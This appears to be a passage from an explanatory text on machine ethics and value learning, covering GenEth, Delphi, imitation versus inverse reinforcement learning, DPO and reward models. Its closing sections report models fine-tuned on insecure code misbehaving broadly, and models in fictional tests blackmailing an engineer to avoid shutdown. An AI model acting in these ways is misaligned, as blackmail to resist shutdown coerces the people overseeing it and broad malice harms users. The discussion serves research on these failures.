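|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin pill | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | Accept | (0, 2) |
| Heart drug | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | Tell | (4, −2) |
| Antibiotic | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | Tell | (2, −2) |

The last column contains the positive cases, which are preferences the principle must produce. Reversing the signs gives the negative cases, which it must not produce. The principle has the form

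$$p(a_1,a_2)=\bigvee_{j}\;\bigwedge_{i}\;\big(\Delta d_i\ge v_{i,j}\big)$$

where Δ*d*ᵢ is how much better action *a*₁ does than action *a*₂ on duty *i*. Each clause *j* sets a minimum *v* for every duty, and *a*₁ counts as preferable if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. GenEth finds the clauses by inductive logic programming, a technique for inferring logical rules from positive and negative examples.

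1. Start with one clause whose minimums are so low that every case passes.
2. Raise the minimums until no negative case passes.
3. If some positive cases now fail, add another clause and raise its minimums until it lets through at least one of them and no negative case.
4. Repeat step 3 until every positive case passes.

After the vitamin pill case, one clause is enough, and it excludes only actions that do 2 worse on autonomy. The heart drug case requires a second clause. An action is now preferable if it does at least 1 better on harm, or if it does no more than 3 worse on harm and no more than 1 worse on autonomy.

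Suppose the robot has this principle when the patient refuses an antibiotic. Telling the doctor scores 2 points better on harm, so it counts as preferable. But accepting the refusal scores only 2 points worse on harm and better on autonomy, so it counts as preferable too, and the robot has no guidance. Once the ethicists decide that the robot should tell the doctor, GenEth tightens the autonomy clause to allow an action to score at most 1 point worse on harm. The robot will then report a refused antibiotic or heart drug, but not refused vitamins. If the two actions differed by exactly 1 point on harm, they would still tie until another verdict broke the tie.

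The program also detects contradictions. If the ethicists decided that the robot should accept a dying patient's refusal of the heart drug, that case might have the same numbers as the earlier one but the opposite verdict. They would then have to add a duty that distinguishes the two patients, or use a wider range of numbers. Anderson and Anderson see this as a way to find out exactly what a disagreement is about. Where ethicists genuinely disagree, they think machines shouldn't make the decision.

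In a test of GenEth's principles, five ethicists answered 28 questions from four domains, including medication reminders and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140 (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, one of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers (85%). About 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, so the test mainly shows that other ethicists share the verdicts behind the principles, and provides less evidence about new cases.

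The driving principle shows how much a principle learned from cases can leave out. GenEth derived it from six cases in which a car could take over from its driver. One clause makes an action preferable if it does better at staying in lane, and another makes it preferable if it does better at preventing imminent harm to people. The principle contradicts itself when a driver swerves out of lane to avoid a pedestrian, because the first clause makes it preferable for the car to take over and hold the lane, while the second makes it preferable to let the driver swerve. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle.

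GenEth is close to value learning because it infers something behind the verdicts and can use it to rank actions nobody has judged. Its duties play the same part as features in inverse reinforcement learning. Anderson and Anderson used logical clauses because they had already proved that fixed weights can't capture every way duties interact. But fixed weights reproduce all six verdicts in the driving cases if staying in lane and preventing harm each get a weight of 2 and the other three duties each get 1. GenEth doesn't learn which considerations matter in a new case. The ethicists have to recognise, for example, that a patient's refusal involves autonomy, and decide how much.

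### 1.7 million judgements

A language model can learn from cases described in ordinary words, so researchers can collect verdicts from the public rather than rely on the few people with the time and training to code cases by hand. The ETHICS benchmark, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, tests whether a model can predict human judgements of straightforward everyday situations. It has separate parts for common-sense morality, justice, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism, so a model can also learn the verdicts of a particular moral theory.

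Delphi learned from part of ETHICS and much other data. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained the model, which has 11 billion parameters, on the Commonsense Norm Bank. The bank contains 1.7 million judgements from four datasets, mostly made by educated white Americans. People made fewer separate judgements than that, because the researchers generated some entries by rewording others. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and paired the new statement with an answer that disagrees.

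Delphi's training works like behaviour cloning, with verdicts in place of actions, and its answers depend on context. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that add such details to simple acts. Whenever a detail made people's verdicts more or less favourable, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it moved by the right amount.

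Delphi was 92.8% accurate on Norm Bank judgements it had not trained on. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 79.5% and GPT-3 scored 60.2%. Delphi's lead over GPT-4 comes partly from familiarity, since Delphi had trained on other judgements from the same collection, and seeing just a few examples raised GPT-3's score to 82.8%. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the data. Predicting these verdicts therefore seems to depend mostly on general knowledge of language and everyday life, plus a little practice with the format.

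Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and treated any disagreement as a sign of bias. Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the statements were reworded to say that people *should* have the right, the figure was 0.2%. The original wording can also be read as a claim about whether people can exercise their rights in practice, which poor people often can't, so some of the 1.3% may reflect that reading rather than prejudice.

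Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was patchy. It correctly treated a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but wrongly treated eating with the left hand as normal in India, where people consider it unclean. It also made some mistakes that people rarely make, especially on strange questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

Two remedies helped somewhat. Jiang and colleagues had annotators correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from its public website and trained a new version on the corrections, which reduced the disagreements about rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid system that breaks an act into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from written rules such as "do not kill". It discards verdicts that conflict with the rest, then takes a majority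 vote. The hybrid did 3.7 percentage points better than Delphi on morally charged questions that Delphi found hard, but 2 points worse on the Norm Bank. It also lets people trace a verdict back to the rules and judgements behind it.

### Objections to a machine that gives verdicts

The first version of Delphi appeared in 2021 and drew a lot of criticism, much of it about particular answers. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) objects to the whole task and argues that such a system is unsafe however accurate it is.

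They argue in part that a line of text leaves out too much. People resolve some moral dilemmas differently when they read about them than when they act them out in virtual reality, and nobody can list in advance which details a judgement will depend on. It can also be unclear from the text what kind of judgement people are making. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sound health advice but hardly a moral judgement. Delphi's success with the 259 situations shows that it can use relevant context when someone supplies it, but this only partly answers the objection, because the researchers chose which details to add.

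Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's opinions. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be very accurate, because there is a true weight and individual errors tend to cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most people share. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, a majority view in parts of Europe. They add that societies have often improved their morals because a minority argued against accepted opinion, and a machine that reproduces accepted opinion leaves no room for such arguments.

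A single verdict also hides how much people agree. If 60% of people call an act wrong and 40% call it okay, a well-trained model will assign roughly those probabilities to the two answers. But if it shows only the more likely answer, users see "wrong", just as they would if everyone agreed. Developers could fix this fairly easily by reporting the split.

Another problem with combining judgements is harder to fix. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that a group's combined judgements can be inconsistent even when every member's are consistent. Suppose three people judge a nurse who revealed a patient's secret. They all accept that this was wrong if and only if she had promised to keep the secret and nobody was in danger.

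| | Had she promised? | Was anyone in danger? | Was it wrong to tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cara | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

Most of the three people say that the nurse had promised, most say that nobody was in danger, and most say that it was not wrong to tell. A machine that learned the majority verdict on each question would give answers that together contradict a rule all three people accept.

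Talat and colleagues mainly object to the step from "is" to "ought". A survey can describe what a population believes about right and wrong, but Delphi outputs "it's wrong", which is a prescription. They also worry about who is responsible for Delphi's verdicts. The crowdworkers who supplied the judgements have no control over the new verdicts built from them, which don't belong to any particular person or company. Talat and colleagues would prefer to make machines safe the way seat belts make cars safe, without having them make judgements.

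Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi as a description of its participants' beliefs, which the researchers say they don't necessarily endorse. They argue that starting from many people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own moral views than starting from principles would, although researchers still have to make some choices. They also appeal to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could look for patterns in people's judgements of cases. Rawls later argued that principles of justice should correct those judgements, and Jiang and colleagues present their hybrid as a step in that direction. They say Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how people should live.

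Whether a verdict is a description depends largely on how people present and use it. "Most of the Americans we asked would call this wrong" is a description, and publishing it doesn't commit anyone to the majority's view. Talat and colleagues are right that Delphi's wording is prescriptive, though they go too far if they mean that no system could predict moral judgements without prescribing. The developers' claim that Delphi is descriptive also becomes less convincing once they use its verdicts to decide what another system should do.

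### What a matching verdict shows

Researchers now use labelled cases mostly to test language models trained in other ways. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. In all but one, researchers asked the models for verdicts, and in 52 they compared the verdicts with a reference such as crowdworkers' answers or expert opinion.

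A high score on such a test shows that a model can predict the reference verdicts when someone has already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues think picking out the facts is 99% of the work. A test case might read "ignoring a phone call from a friend during working hours". An assistant managing someone's messages would see hundreds of emails, calls and calendar entries, and would have to notice that one missed call mattered. Among the 69 papers, Snoswell and colleagues counted only one that gave models raw information of this kind, and only three that tested whether a model could tell it needed to know more.

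Matching the verdict also doesn't show that the model has good reasons. About half the papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the justification had led to the verdict. A model may also have seen the test cases during training, since many are public.

Snoswell and colleagues also doubt that there is usually a correct verdict to match. Reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral questions, so a model that disagrees with the majority may still give a reasonable answer. They would rather test whether the model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether it can justify its verdicts and whether its mistakes are understandable. Only 10 of the papers examined whether verdicts were reasonable in this sense.

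Recent language models do well on some of these tests and poorly on others. In several studies, people rated models' moral reasoning as equal to or better than humans', at least in particular contexts, and the more recent models did especially well. But results on consistency were discouraging, and models seemed unable to pick out morally relevant features in sound, pictures and video. The survey's searches ended in July 2025, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of 2026, which may have improved on both.

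### From a verdict to a choice

A system can judge moral cases very well and still behave badly, just as a planner can predict that crossing the flower bed will annoy its owner and cross it anyway. Snoswell and colleagues report that language models' understanding of morality is far ahead of their behaviour. They see this as an opportunity because checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, so a model that recognises good conduct could help train another model to behave well.

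Suppose an assistant has to get a patient a doctor's appointment, and a system like Delphi estimates how likely people are to judge each option morally wrong.

| Option | Value for the task | Chance that people would call it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Join the waiting list | 3 | 2% |
| Exaggerate the symptoms | 8 | 60% |
| Invent a chest pain | 10 | 95% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1% |

Developers could use the verdicts as a *filter* that removes any option people would probably call wrong. The assistant would then join the waiting list even if lying were worth a thousand points, because the filter doesn't weigh wrongness against success at the task. If every useful option were slightly questionable, a strict filter would remove them all.

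They could instead subtract a *penalty* in proportion to the chance that people would call the option wrong. If the penalty is 5 points for an option people would certainly call wrong, inventing a chest pain scores 10 − 4.75, or 5.25, and still comes out best. If the penalty is 10 points, inventing the pain scores 0.5 and the waiting list scores 2.8, so the assistant behaves honestly. The assistant's behaviour changes with the size of the penalty, even though the verdicts stay the same. The labelled cases don't determine that size, since people only said that lying was wrong and not how much an appointment is worth.

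The verdict could also serve as the *reward*, so that the assistant learns to do whatever people are least likely to call wrong. In this example, it would do nothing. To get it to do the task, the developers would have to reward that as well, and they would again have to decide how much weight to give each reward.

GenEth's principle already compares actions, so a robot can use it to rank the available actions and take the first, whereas Delphi needed other systems to act on its verdicts. Jiang and colleagues paired Delphi with a language model that writes short stories. At each step, the language model proposed several sentences, and Delphi's verdicts determined which one to keep. Human readers scored the resulting stories at least 12% higher than the best alternatives on care, fairness and similar qualities, and the writing was no worse. Other researchers have used Delphi to steer players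 in text-based games away from harmful actions and to make chatbots safer.

Delphi suits stories and text games because everything in them is already in words. A household robot moves its arms and an office assistant sends data to a booking system, so something has to describe these acts before Delphi can judge them. That description may determine the verdict. If the assistant invents a chest pain and this is described as "telling the receptionist about the patient's symptoms", Delphi would approve it even if its verdicts always matched people's.

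## When copying behaviour and inferring values are the same calculation

Under some conditions, a robot that learns a policy by copying the walker and a robot that learns a reward function by inferring the walker's values do the same calculation and get the same answer.

### One choice

The walker goes round the flower bed nine times in ten, so behaviour cloning learns the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Now suppose a value learner uses the noisy-rational model with *b* set to 1, and its builders let it give each route any score at all. The record is most probable when the model predicts exactly 0.9 and 0.1, which happens when

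$$U_i=\log p_i+c$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of trips on which the walker took route *i*, and *c* is any constant. If *c* is zero, going round scores −0.1 and crossing scores −2.3. The noisy-rational formula turns these scores back into the shares, 0.9 and 0.1. The value learner has minimised the same sum as the copier and expressed the result as logarithms, so its scores contain no more information about the flowers than the copier's probabilities do.

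Language models similarly score every possible next token and convert the scores into probabilities with the same formula. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) sets out an equivalence between supervised fine-tuning and a form of inverse reinforcement learning. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes a similar argument about a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and concludes that this training builds an implicit reward reflecting the logical consistency of the data. The mathematics supports the existence of an implicit reward but not its link to logical consistency, because a model trained on muddled text would also have an implicit reward, which would favour muddled text.

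The two robots may differ once the builders restrict the reward to features that several situations share. With the earlier figures of 0.5 points for each minute and about 4.2 for trampling, the model predicts that the walker will take the detour on 31% of trips if roadworks lengthen it to 12 minutes. A robot that stored one number per route couldn't make this prediction. A copier could if its probabilities depended on a weighted sum of minutes and tramplings, because for a single choice the two models would be the same. The shared features therefore make the prediction possible, whether the robot copies behaviour or infers values.

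A reward becomes more useful when the consequences of actions change. If someone lays a plank over the flower bed, crossing loses only the 1 point for the two minutes. A planner whose reward counts trampled flowers will then cross, but a copier that has learned "go round with probability 0.9" will still go round nine times in ten.

The robots can also differ if they optimise harder than the person did. In the garden, a planner would always go round, and so would a copier that always took the walker's most common route. But copying the most common choice can fail when a route takes several steps. Suppose the left turn at a fork leads to one route worth 2 points, and the right turn leads to four routes worth 1 point each. A person who chooses among whole routes by the noisy-rational formula turns right about 60% of the time, because more routes lead that way. A copier that always takes the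 most common turn goes right and scores 1, while a planner that knows the rewards goes left and scores 2.

### Matching what the demonstrator visits

For tasks with many steps, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what a machine ends up doing if it infers a reward and then learns to maximise it. Their answer uses the *occupancy measure* of a policy, which is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

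$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

Ho and Ermon proved that if the algorithm may choose any reward for each state and action, maximum-entropy inference followed by reinforcement learning gives a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. No two policies have the same occupancy measure, so inferring a reward and then optimising it reproduces the demonstrator's policy.

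Algorithms that repeatedly adjust a guessed reward stop once the robot visits each state as often as the demonstrator did. The final reward is a set of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint that these visits match, like a price that balances supply and demand.

In practice, builders limit which rewards the algorithm can choose. Let ψ be a penalty that is larger for rewards the builders consider less plausible. Ho and Ermon's general result is that the machine ends up with the policy

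$$\arg\min_{\pi}\;\psi^{*}(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)-H(\pi)$$

where ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and *H* is the policy's entropy. The function ψ\*, which follows from ψ, measures how far the machine's visits are from the demonstrator's. If the builders allow only weighted sums of minutes and tramplings, with limited weights, ψ\* compares only the totals of those two features, as Abbeel and Ng's method did. The robot then has no reason to copy the walker's habit of greeting the neighbour. So a decision about which values are plausible is also a decision about which parts of someone's conduct to copy.

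Exact matching works badly with real recordings because a finite record leaves out most states, and a machine that matched it exactly would have to avoid every missing state. Ho and Ermon therefore developed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the machine's actions from the demonstrator's. The machine gets reward for actions the classifier labels as the demonstrator's, and training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the machine's policy.

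They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with programs trained by reinforcement learning as the demonstrators. On most of the harder tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest, making a humanoid figure walk, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed less data on one task, reaching for a target. GAIL probably did better elsewhere because it practised in the simulator, where training could detect mistakes that led it to states the demonstrator never visited. It needed about as much practice as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward.

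Researchers disagree about whether to call GAIL inverse reinforcement learning. It came out of work in that field, but the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't fully classify it that way because GAIL doesn't recover the reward function.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

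Their derivation starts from the usual objective in RLHF, the reward minus λ times the divergence from the starting model π₀. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities of all the replies to prompt *x* add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

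Nobody can calculate *Z*(*x*) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two replies' rewards, and *Z*(*x*) is the same for both, so it cancels. Training can therefore minimise

$$-E\left[\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l))}}\right],\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

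This is the formula for training a reward model, with the policy's log-ratio in place of the reward. Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B in 80 comparisons out of 100, the starting model gives the two equally often, and λ is 1. After training, the model gives A 80% of the time. The implicit rewards are then log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, for A and log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, for B. The gap between them is ln 4, the same gap a separate reward model would learn.

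Each training step in direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model could degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and holding a conversation.

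The implicit reward leaves out the term that depends only on the prompt. It can rank two replies to the same prompt, but it can't show whether one person got a better answer than someone who gave a different prompt. RLHF has the same limitation, since adding a constant to every reply's reward for one prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes it hard to classify methods by their components. It has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, yet in theory it reaches the same policy as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from the same preference data. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, it also learns from rejected replies. If RLHF counts as value learning, DPO should too.

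### When judging is easier than doing

Developers of the most capable models usually train a separate reward model, and it usually helps, even though it looks redundant in theory. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training with or without one gives the same result, however little data there is, if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and policy can represent the same set of rewards. A reward model also can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on.

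Swamy and colleagues reproduced this puzzle under controlled conditions. They trained language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They trained one version with DPO on human comparisons. For the other, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, from the same starting model with one layer added. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers trained the language model on those pairs, again using DPO with the same settings.

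With GPT-4o as the judge, the version with the reward model won roughly 10 to 12 percentage points more often across datasets of different sizes. The reward model could even improve a model that had already trained directly on the human comparisons, without any new ones. Swamy and colleagues examined six explanations.

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model's own summaries are more informative to train on | Their labels came from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so they added no information about people |
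| Training on fixed comparisons lets the model drift too far from its starting point | Both versions had the same penalty for drifting, and the gap remained |
| Extra examples make good policies easier to find, even if they are redundant | Nearly tripling the set of posts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The reward model still helped when all the data came from a single model |
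| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar summaries | They did, but they also did better on familiar ones, which this doesn't explain |
| Judging a summary is simpler than writing one | This fits all the results above, and two further tests |

Swamy and colleagues favour the last explanation, but accept that some of the others may contribute. In their maze example, a machine that judges routes only has to learn that a good one reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a machine that walks the maze has to know which way to turn at every junction. If networks can learn simple rules from fewer examples, the comparisons may be enough to teach a network to judge outputs well but not to produce good ones. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that do well by a fairly simple standard. Ng and Russell had made much the same case for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

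If the hypothesis is right, a reward model won't help when writing is as simple as judging. In the first test, the summaries were only two words long, and the reward model improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In the second, it didn't help at all. That test scored each summary by how many words it shared, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. A judge would practically have to memorise the references, and a writer who had memorised them could just copy them out.

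Two other results fit. A reward model much smaller than the language model was about as good at picking summaries as one of the same size. And when the researchers scored summaries by the sum of a policy's log-probabilities, as DPO does without the starting model, the scores predicted new comparisons less well than a separate reward model's did. The reason may be that a policy has to score unfinished work. In the noisy-rational model, the score of a next step *a* in situation *s* is

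$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{\xi}e^{\,r(\xi)}$$

where the sum covers every way of finishing the task after that step. At the fork described earlier, this gives 2 for turning left and about 2.4 for turning right. A reward model only has to rate the five finished routes, but a policy has to know at the fork what lies beyond each turning.

All these experiments concern summaries, and nobody directly measured how complicated the judge and the writer were. In the two-word test, unlike the main one, GPT-4o supplied the comparisons. But the hypothesis led to a prediction that could easily have failed, and it explains how two methods can be equivalent in theory while one works better with the data people actually have.

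### A reward from demonstrations alone

The same reasoning suggests that developers might get more from demonstrations by learning a reward from them than by copying them, provided the reward is simple. One method trains a model by treating demonstrations as preferred replies and the model's own replies as rejected ones. Swamy and colleagues proved that a version of this method called SPIN changes the model, on average, exactly as supervised fine-tuning does, because its only reward is the model's own log-probabilities.

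Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restricted the reward to eight features of a reply. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five describe the topic, and one is the length. Their method, PARED, works much like GAIL:

1. Collect demonstrations and the model's own replies to the same prompts.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell them apart, using only the eight features, their squares and their products.
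3. Reward the model for replies that the classifier considers likely to be demonstrations, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.
4. Retrain the classifier as the model's replies change, and return to step 3.

Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which answered each of 2,000 prompts once for adults and once for children. Wiliński and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each audience and one 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, for both audiences. Another language model then compared the trained model's replies with those of the original Qwen2.5.

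| Training | Win rate with 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate with 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness only | 73.8% | – |

With plenty of demonstrations, copying beat PARED on its own, but PARED improved the fine-tuned model further without training on the demonstrated replies again. With few demonstrations, PARED on its own beat copying, which is expected if a simple reward takes fewer examples to learn. The method in the last row averaged the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores with equal weight, and it made the fine-tuned model worse. PARED therefore seems to have learned something from the demonstrations about how to combine the features.

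Other tests were less consistent. With a model from Google's Gemma family, PARED raised the win rate after fine-tuning from 50.1% to 61.8%, but a plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores raised it to 75.9%. On a different set of prompts, Qwen2.5 did better with PARED alone (71.7%) than with fine-tuning followed by PARED (66.6%). PARED also uses information from outside the demonstrations, since the helpfulness and harmlessness scores depend on how another model interprets those words.

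With so few features, developers can see what the reward favours. Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and then left it fixed. Its weights favoured long replies, and the fine-tuned model's average reply grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. By then the classifier scored a demonstration above one of the model's replies only about 8% of the time, and the win rate fell to 58.1%. When they retrained the classifier regularly, the average stayed near 650 tokens.

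The weights are therefore a poor guide to what the demonstrator values. They describe how the demonstrations differ from the model's current replies, so they must change as those replies change. If the model became a perfect copy, the classifier could not distinguish its replies from the demonstrations, and every reply would get the same reward, whatever the demonstrator valued.

PARED improved on the fine-tuned model without copying the demonstrations more closely, at least as measured by the eight features. A statistical distance between the features of the model's replies and those of the demonstrations roughly tripled during training, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the judge's assessment of the replies improved. The model may have become more helpful than a close copy would be. But its replies were also longer than the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens, and Wiliński and colleagues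 acknowledge that the judge may simply have favoured their length or style.

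## What each method does in situations its data did not cover

A machine that copies behaviour and one that learns values are hardest to tell apart in situations like those in their training data. Researchers call a difference between the situations in the training data and those a machine meets in use *distribution shift*, and something as ordinary as an afternoon of gardening can cause it.

### Changes to the garden

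The value-learning robot loses half a point for each minute of walking, and about 4.2 or 6.4 points for trampling the flowers, depending on how reliable its builders assumed the walker to be. If someone paves over the flower bed, crossing it no longer tramples any flowers, so this robot crosses, as it would if a plank lay over the bed. The copying robot still usually goes round.

Suppose instead that the flowers stay and roadworks lengthen the detour to 20 minutes. The 18 extra minutes carry a penalty of 9 points, which is more than either estimate for the flowers, so the value learner walks through the tulips. That is right if the walker was weighing flowers against time, but wrong if the bed belongs to a neighbour who asked people to keep off, and the walker treats this as a rule and broke it once through carelessness. The copier, which was never taught the rule, keeps off the bed on nine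 trips in ten.

| Change | Robot that copied the route | Robot that learned a cost for trampled flowers | What the walker would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone paves over the bed | Usually goes round | Crosses | Cross |
| The gardener replants the flowers on the path that goes round | Usually goes round, through the flowers | Crosses the bare soil | Cross |
| Builders fill the bed with concrete, which is still wet | Usually goes round | Crosses, leaving footprints | Go round |
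| The detour takes 20 minutes | Usually goes round | Crosses, through the flowers | Cross if the flowers had a price, go round if "keep off" was a rule |

The value learner leaves footprints in the wet concrete because the recorded garden had no concrete, so the reward it inferred has no penalty for them. The copier avoids the concrete by luck. Copying works in a new situation when the old conduct is still right, even if nobody knows why. Inferring values works when the reward includes everything that the change affects. Neither method is better in general, because a change can make either condition false.

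More data could show whether the walker weighs the flowers against time or follows a rule of protecting them. A walker who weighs them would take the 20-minute detour on fewer than one trip in 100 by the lower estimate, and on about one in five by the higher. A walker who follows the rule but lapses one evening in ten would take it nine times in ten. A couple of weeks of watching during the roadworks would probably be enough to tell which is right. But the robot's record contains only 6-minute detours, so its builders decided the question themselves by giving the reward a finite penalty, which assumes that the walker weighs the flowers against time.

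### Learning the weather instead of the tanks

The garden reward counted the right thing, trampled flowers, but a machine that learns from labelled outcomes has to work out what the labels have in common and may pick the wrong feature. Soares calls this an unforeseen induction and illustrates it with an old parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. The program did extremely well, even on photographs held back from training, but failed on new ones. Its makers had photographed empty woods on a sunny day and woods with tanks on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

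Soares's other example, the animatronic puppets, shows the same mistake in learning values. In the garden, if every intact bed in the labelled photographs is in bloom, a robot might learn to value red petals and rate a bed of plastic tulips just as highly. A copier can make this mistake too, as the network that braked for the brake light did. But a planner searches for whatever outcome scores highest, so it is more likely to find cases where the feature it learned to value is present without the thing it was meant to value.

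As a remedy, Soares proposes a machine that notices which features its data gives little information about, and asks about them. A robot like that would ask about the wet concrete, but there are endless other features it could ask about. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and doesn't ask whether happy people need brains until long after its programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but a machine would already need to know a good deal about human values to recognize this. This problem was harder in 2015 than it is now. A modern language model would probably ask about brains first, since human writing is full of evidence about what people care about.

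### New mazes and new card values

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) describe an early test much like the paved garden. Their machine learned from demonstrations in a simulated maze, and they then moved the gap in the wall. In another task, a four-legged robot lost the use of two legs and needed a new way of walking. The copied policies failed in both tasks. A learned reward could train a new policy that worked, but only if the reward depended on the state alone, not on the action. That fits the earlier distinction between penalising the act of crossing and penalising ruined flowers. The test favoured learned rewards because the goal stayed the same and the machine could practise again after the change.

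*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to copy example answers, with reinforcement learning, which trains it by scoring its own attempts. In one task, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved the models' results under the new rule, whereas supervised fine-tuning made them worse. Fine-tuning was still useful as a first step, because it taught the model to answer in a form that a program could check. That program supplied the scores, so the experiment doesn't test whether a machine can learn from people how answers should be scored.

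### When bad examples spread

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than to repeat its examples, so bad examples can do damage in situations unlike the ones they cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes, and the models began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

Jagadeesh and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. As one would expect, its scores on two health tests fell, by 0.35 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores on three tests of general conduct also fell, by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27.

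One explanation is that a language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning makes some of them more likely. A character who hides security holes in code is more often malicious than conscientious, so examples of such code make malicious replies more likely everywhere. Some direct evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity in language models that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening these patterns made the models misbehave across many tasks. Wichers and colleagues found that bad examples do less harm if the training prompts include instructions to misbehave. Perhaps this is because the examples are then evidence of obedience instead of malice.

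This complicates the distinction between copying conduct and inferring what lies behind it. Fine-tuning on examples is a form of copying, yet the resulting model can act as if it had inferred a character from them. Nobody chose this effect, which was unexpected and unwelcome in these experiments.

### Examples that include reasons

The next question is whether good examples spread too. In 2025, Anthropic reported that language models from several companies, including its own Claude, sometimes took seriously unethical actions in fictional scenarios. For example, a model working as an email assistant might blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for training that would stop this.

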